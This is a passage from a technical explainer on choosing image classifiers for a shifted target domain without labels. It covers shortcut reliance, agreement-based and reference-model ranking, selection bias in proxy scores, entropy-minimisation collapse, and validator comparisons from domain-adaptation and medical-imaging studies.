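One remedy is to train candidates that are less likely to share a shortcut. This improves the ranking by agreement only if enough of them are right. With three bird models and two shortcut models, and independent errors between the bird models, mean agreement is 0.47 for each bird model and 0.43 for each shortcut model, so the ranking is now correct, but only narrowly. The shortcut models are still more confident, so ranking by mean confidence still puts one of them first.

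Using different training methods does not guarantee a varied pool of models. On MetaShift, an image dataset with a background shortcut, Liang and colleagues also trained models with invariant risk minimisation, V-REx and GroupDRO, which focuses on the worst-performing group. These models' accuracies still followed the same kind of curve. Chen and colleagues mention methods that train models to disagree, but do not test a pool built that way. They also warn that their method gives no benefit if the models are all similar.

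Comparing every candidate with a reference model from outside the pool avoids relying on the pool's majority. Baek and colleagues mention earlier work by Chuang and colleagues, who used models trained to produce similar features across domains as stand-ins for the true labels. In the invented pool, a reference model with 70% target accuracy and independent errors agrees with the bird model on 62% of photos and with each shortcut model on 34%, so ranking by agreement correctly puts the bird model first.

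The reference has to be more accurate than chance on the photos where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, whatever its overall accuracy. If it is only 40% accurate on those photos, it agrees with the bird model on 44% of them and with each shortcut model on 58%, so it ranks the shortcut models higher. A large foundation model such as the one FRAP uses may have learned the same association between birds and backgrounds from its own training data.

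### Labels for groups and tests for a known cue

If the conservation group suspects that a model relies on the background, it can label the background in its held-out source photos and measure accuracy on those that show a bird on the unexpected background. Among 1,000 photos with the Waterbirds mix, there are about 50 of these. The bird model would be right on about 40 of them and each shortcut model on about five. This needs no target labels, but the group must know the cue and have photos where the cue points to the wrong label.

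Recent studies show that robust training still depends heavily on group labels. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), choosing settings by source accuracy produced models that relied heavily on shortcuts. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) compares several methods, some of which need no group labels during training, but it uses group labels to choose every method's final checkpoint. Its results therefore do not show how well the methods would work without these labels.

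Kumar's method finds the exceptions without group labels. It flags training images whose predictions change easily, then gives them more influence in a new round of training. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when using true group labels. The conservation group could use the method to add a better candidate, but it could not safely rank its existing candidates by their accuracy on the flagged images, because networks can memorise exceptions in the training set. In the reproducibility study, models often had perfect accuracy on minority groups in training but poor accuracy on the same groups in held-out data.

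Mohammad and Younis test for a known cue directly, and also estimate how often it misleads on the target. Their score is

source error + Σ (reliance on a cue × share of target questions on which it misleads).

One method measures reliance on scene context by erasing an object from labelled source images and asking each model whether the object is there. It subtracts the model's error on questions about an unrelated absent object in the same edited image from its error on questions about the erased one. A separate detector then estimates the share of misleading questions on the target. The candidate models don't have to be run on the target, but the method is not fully label-free, because checking the detector took 650 to 1,200 labelled images from the same collection as the target.

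A preregistered test used new images from two collections, OpenImages and Objects365, with misleading cues in 80% of questions. The model chosen by source accuracy had an error of 30.4%, compared with 18.8% for the model chosen by the proposed score. On COCO, where most models coped with the misleading questions, the score did no better than source accuracy.

The cue used to measure reliance must also closely match the cue in the shifted data. Ranking models by their reliance on text that denied an object gave a partly reversed order for stickers that named a different object, with a correlation of −0.50. Measuring reliance on the background did little to help rank ten vision-language models on Waterbirds, because changing the background hardly affected their accuracy.

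### A few target labels

In the invented pool, the bird model and a shortcut model disagree on 74% of the photos, and the bird model is right on 97% of those. Labelling three of these disputed photos and choosing the model that is right on more of them would therefore pick the bird model more than 99% of the time. A shared shortcut makes comparisons without labels unreliable, but it also creates many disagreements that labels can resolve.

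Mohammad and Younis also tested using labels for randomly chosen target questions instead of disputed ones. The table gives average regret, in points, on target sets where 80% of questions are misleading.

| Target | Source accuracy | 24 labels | 100 labels | 400 labels | Their score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| OpenImages | 13.0 | 5.1 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Objects365 | 12.3 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

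On OpenImages and Objects365, 24 labels removed more than half the regret of choosing by source accuracy. On COCO, where the choice of model mattered less, they slightly increased regret. The proposed score did better than a few hundred labels on the first two collections, but its detector had already used 650 labels. One set of detector labels can serve many targets from the same collection, so labeling it could be worthwhile for someone with many sites. With only one new site and no idea which shortcut to test for, the conservation group would do better to label photos on which its candidate models disagree.

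## What happens when a proxy is selected for or trained on

So far the set of candidate models has been fixed. But the conservation group could train a hundred versions of a classifier and keep the one with the best proxy score, or use the unlabelled new photos to train a classifier to score well. Either way, a high score is weaker evidence of accuracy.

### Picking the highest of many scores

Suppose each candidate's score is its target accuracy plus a bias. Across candidates, accuracy and bias are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations σ_a and σ_b. Let m be the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.5 for 100. On average, the top score then exceeds the mean score by

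m × √(σ_a² + σ_b²).

Accuracy accounts for only a share σ_a²/(σ_a² + σ_b²) of the variation in scores, so it makes up the same share of this lead. The expected gain in accuracy over a random pick is therefore

r × σ_a × m,

where r = σ_a/√(σ_a² + σ_b²) is the linear correlation between score and accuracy. The table gives the results in points for σ_a = 2.

| Candidates | Standard deviation of bias | Lead of the top score | Gain in accuracy | Gain from picking the best candidate |
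|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 2 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 6 | 15.8 | 1.6 | 5.0 |

The largest lead in score comes with the smallest gain in accuracy. A larger search helps if the extra candidates resemble the first ones, as in the second row. But a search over more hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate) usually includes more unusual values, which can increase the biases more than the differences in accuracy. If going from 10 to 100 candidates also raises the standard deviation of the bias from 2 to 6, the expected gain falls from 2.2 to 1.6 points, even though the larger pool contains a better model.

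Real biases can be worse than normally distributed ones. Suppose 1% of settings produce a model that labels every photo "coyote" with complete confidence. A search over 10 settings has a 10% chance of including such a model, and a search over 100 has a 63% chance. Whenever the search includes one, ranking by mean confidence would put it first.

Rank correlation can hide this problem. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022), in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, imagine a score that orders every model correctly except the one it ranks first, which has 0% accuracy. In a real example, they ranked models trained on OfficeHome's real-world photos by the entropy of their predictions on its artworks. The rank correlation was 0.845, but models with accuracies from 40% to 70% had nearly the same score. A version of the correlation that gives more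 weight to models with high scores or high accuracy was only 0.247.

### Training on entropy or a penalty

Some methods adapt a trained classifier to new inputs by minimising the entropy of its predictions on them. Researchers call this test-time adaptation when it happens while the model is in use. In a two-class task with raw output z and probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the entropy changes with z at a rate of

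−z × p(1 − p).

Minimising entropy pushes positive outputs up and negative outputs down, whether or not the answers are right. If it only makes the outputs larger in magnitude, mean confidence rises and accuracy stays the same.

Minimising entropy can also lower accuracy. Suppose the group adapts a single constant that the model adds to every output, and a positive output means "fox". Two photos of foxes have outputs of 1 and a photo of a coyote has an output of −1, so all three answers are right. The two foxes outweigh the coyote, so the constant rises. Eventually the coyote's output passes zero and the model calls it a fox too. Entropy keeps falling towards zero, but accuracy has dropped from 100% to 67%. Real methods adapt more weights than this, but a model that gives every input the same label with certainty still has the lowest possible entropy. Information maximisation guards against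 this collapse by also rewarding an even spread of predictions over the classes.

Training on an invariance penalty causes a different problem, because it can bring every candidate's penalty close to zero. Suppose each candidate is about 85% accurate at two old sites, measured on 500 held-out photos from each. The measured difference in accuracy between the sites then has a standard error of 2.3 points. If training has reduced every candidate's true difference to less than 1 point, a ranking by measured difference mostly reflects sampling noise. The candidates may still differ greatly in accuracy at the new site.

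### Candidates adapted to the target

Unsupervised domain adaptation trains a model on labelled source data and unlabelled target data. Its loss is the source loss plus a weighted adaptation term, and some of these terms are almost the same as the label-free proxies. Batch nuclear-norm maximisation (BNM), for example, trains a model to raise the nuclear norm of its target predictions. A validator is a proxy used to choose among the resulting models.

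Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, tested 13 validators on more than 80,000 models, trained with ten adaptation methods for 11 shifts between medical datasets. Every task had two classes. The table averages their reported balanced accuracies, in per cent, over the 11 targets. The first column of figures covers checkpoints trained only on the source, and the second covers checkpoints from all the adaptation methods combined.

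| Model chosen by | Source-only training | All adaptation methods |
|---|---|---|
| Target labels | 79.9 | 84.5 |
| DEV-N | 73.4 | 74.2 |
| Source loss | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| ClassAMI | 71.1 | 73.2 |
| Information maximisation | 74.2 | 71.5 |
| Soft neighbourhood density | 70.2 | 69.9 |
| Nuclear norm | 74.3 | 67.4 |
| Entropy | 64.8 | 54.1 |

Deep Embedded Validation reweights the source data, and DEV-N is a version of it that rescales the weights to avoid extreme scores. ClassAMI clusters the target features and measures how well the clusters match the predicted classes.

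Adaptation raised the accuracy of the best available model by 4.6 points, but hardly any validator selected more accurate models as a result. The nuclear norm was the best validator for source-only models but one of the worst for the adapted pool, where the models it selected were 6.9 points less accurate than its source-only selections. Accuracy fell by 10.7 points with entropy and changed by less than a point with DEV-N and source loss, which rely on source labels. The best validator on the adapted pool did only 0.4 points better than choosing a source-only checkpoint by source loss.

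On four of the 11 targets, the model with the lowest entropy had a balanced accuracy of 50.0%, which is what a model scores if it gives every patient the same diagnosis, so it had probably collapsed. The correlation between entropy and accuracy would have been little help in predicting this. On one of these targets, a shift between two collections of brain scans, entropy had an average rank correlation of 0.62 with accuracy among models trained with DALN, but the models selected by lowest entropy were 50.0% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best models.

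Direct training on a score cannot fully explain the losses. MixVal, which tests models on blends of target images, also lost about 10 points on the adapted pool, although none of the methods trains on its score. Collapse can also make models consistent on blended images.

Soft neighbourhood density, which Saito and colleagues introduced in 2021, has a similar weakness. It measures how similar each target input's features are to those of every other input, turns the similarities into probabilities and takes their entropy. The score is high when each input has many close neighbours, which can mean that the model groups the classes well, but the score can be even higher when the model merges them. Suppose a model separates 500 fox photos from 500 coyote photos into two tight, distant clusters. Each photo has 499 close neighbours, so the score is about log 499, or 6.2. A model that puts all 1,000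 photos in one tight cluster scores about log 999, or 6.9, even though it cannot tell foxes from coyotes.

Musgrave and colleagues compared validators on a million checkpoints from ten adaptation methods and 31 pairs of source and target. Soft neighbourhood density did worst. Source accuracy was the best validator on two of the four groups of datasets and, on average, for six of the ten methods. The nuclear norm was best on the other two groups, where source accuracy did poorly, even though the pool included models trained with BNM. Including such models therefore does not always ruin the score. But Musgrave and colleagues had proposed the nuclear norm validator themselves, so the medical results are a useful independent test.

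### Whether a validator favours its own training method

In a separate study, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, suggest that a validator may mostly nominate models whose training objective resembles its own criterion. They propose a selection method that limits this:

1. Each validator nominates one checkpoint from each adaptation method.
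2. The nominated checkpoints' probabilities are averaged for each target image, and the most probable class becomes its reference label.
3. Each candidate's score is the share of reference labels it matches, computed separately for each class and then averaged.

A model that always gives the same answer matches all of one class and none of the other, so in a two-class task it scores only 50%. Over seven targets, the chosen models averaged 84.5% accuracy, compared with 81.5% for DEV-N, the best single validator, and 90.8% for the best available models. When each validator instead nominated checkpoints from the whole pool, accuracy fell to 81.7%, which was lower than the 83.0% from building the reference from every checkpoint without validators.

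Xiong and colleagues did not test their explanation, but two results in *How Far from Clinical Deployment?* fit it. That study uses minimum class confusion (MCC) as both an adaptation method and a validator. On two targets, the MCC validator almost certainly chose MCC-trained models every time, because its picks from the whole pool had the same average accuracy and standard deviation as its picks from MCC-trained models alone. Those picks were 73.6% and 54.0% accurate, while its picks from models trained with another method, DANN, were 80.7% and 66.3% accurate.

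There is less evidence that training on a score harms rankings within a single method. Averaged over the 11 targets, the nuclear norm's regret was 11.2 points among BNM-trained models and 9.9 among models from the other seven general-purpose methods. But source loss also had higher regret on the BNM-trained models, 10.7 points against 8.9, so these models may be harder to rank. Training on a score may harm rankings most when only some of the candidates were trained on it.

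### Training that does not target the proxy

ODP-Bench gives more reassuring results for pools trained to cope with distribution shift. Yu and colleagues trained separate pools on PACS with ERM and four other methods: SWAD, CORAL, Mixup and RSC (which makes a network rely less on its strongest features). The table gives rank correlations with target accuracy.

| Training method | Average of ten proxies | Agreement | Neighbourhood invariance | Nuclear norm | COT |
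|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.553 | 0.909 | 0.825 | 0.769 | 0.498 |
| SWAD | 0.569 | 0.856 | 0.778 | 0.730 | 0.605 |
| CORAL | 0.569 | 0.885 | 0.740 | 0.719 | 0.599 |
| RSC | 0.595 | 0.893 | 0.728 | 0.762 | 0.534 |
| Mixup | 0.620 | 0.854 | 0.798 | 0.758 | 0.804 |

The average across proxies was slightly higher for all four methods than for ERM. Yu and colleagues suggest that these methods make target performance easier to predict by narrowing the gap between source and target performance. But three of the four best proxies on the ERM pool (agreement, neighbourhood invariance and the nuclear norm) did worse with all four methods. The average still rose because weaker proxies such as COT improved.

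The results suggest that robust training does little general harm to proxies, at least on PACS. They do not test the effect of training on a proxy itself, because none of the four methods trains directly on any of the ten proxies. SWAD seeks flatness and CORAL reduces feature differences, but ODP-Bench tests neither quantity as a proxy. Each pool also contains models from only one training method, so the results do not show whether a proxy would correctly rank a SWAD model against an ERM model.

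Researchers have also reported that test-time adaptation strengthens agreement-on-the-line, but the simpler version of that method would still rank models by source accuracy.

### When to hold back a second proxy

The group could keep one proxy out of training and selection, and use it to check the chosen model. In the earlier example with 100 candidates and a bias of 2 points, the chosen model leads by 7.1 points on the first proxy, and half of that is bias. On a second proxy with independent biases, it would lead by 3.5 points on average, which is its true gain in accuracy. But if the two proxies' biases have the same standard deviation and a correlation of 0.8, the expected lead on the second is 6.4 points. Negative entropy would therefore be a nearly useless check on mean confidence, because overconfidence raises both.

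If the group only wants to pick the best of 100 finished candidates, it should use all its proxies to choose. Averaging two equally good proxies with independent biases raises the expected gain from 3.5 to 4.1 points. Holding back a proxy is more useful when the group trains on the first one and must then choose between the adapted model and the original. If it adapted the model by minimising entropy, it could count how often the model predicts each species, which would reveal a complete collapse. It could also check whether accuracy on the labelled old photos has fallen.

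The check loses its value if the group keeps trying new models until one passes, because that selects on the second proxy too. A few target labels are a better check, since a model cannot raise its accuracy on them just by becoming more confident. In *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, Xiong and colleagues labelled five scans for each brain-scan target and 1% of the images for the other targets, then chose the model with the highest accuracy on the labelled data. The chosen models averaged 74.8%, slightly above the 74.2% for DEV-N. With 25 scans or 5% of the images, they averaged 79.5%.
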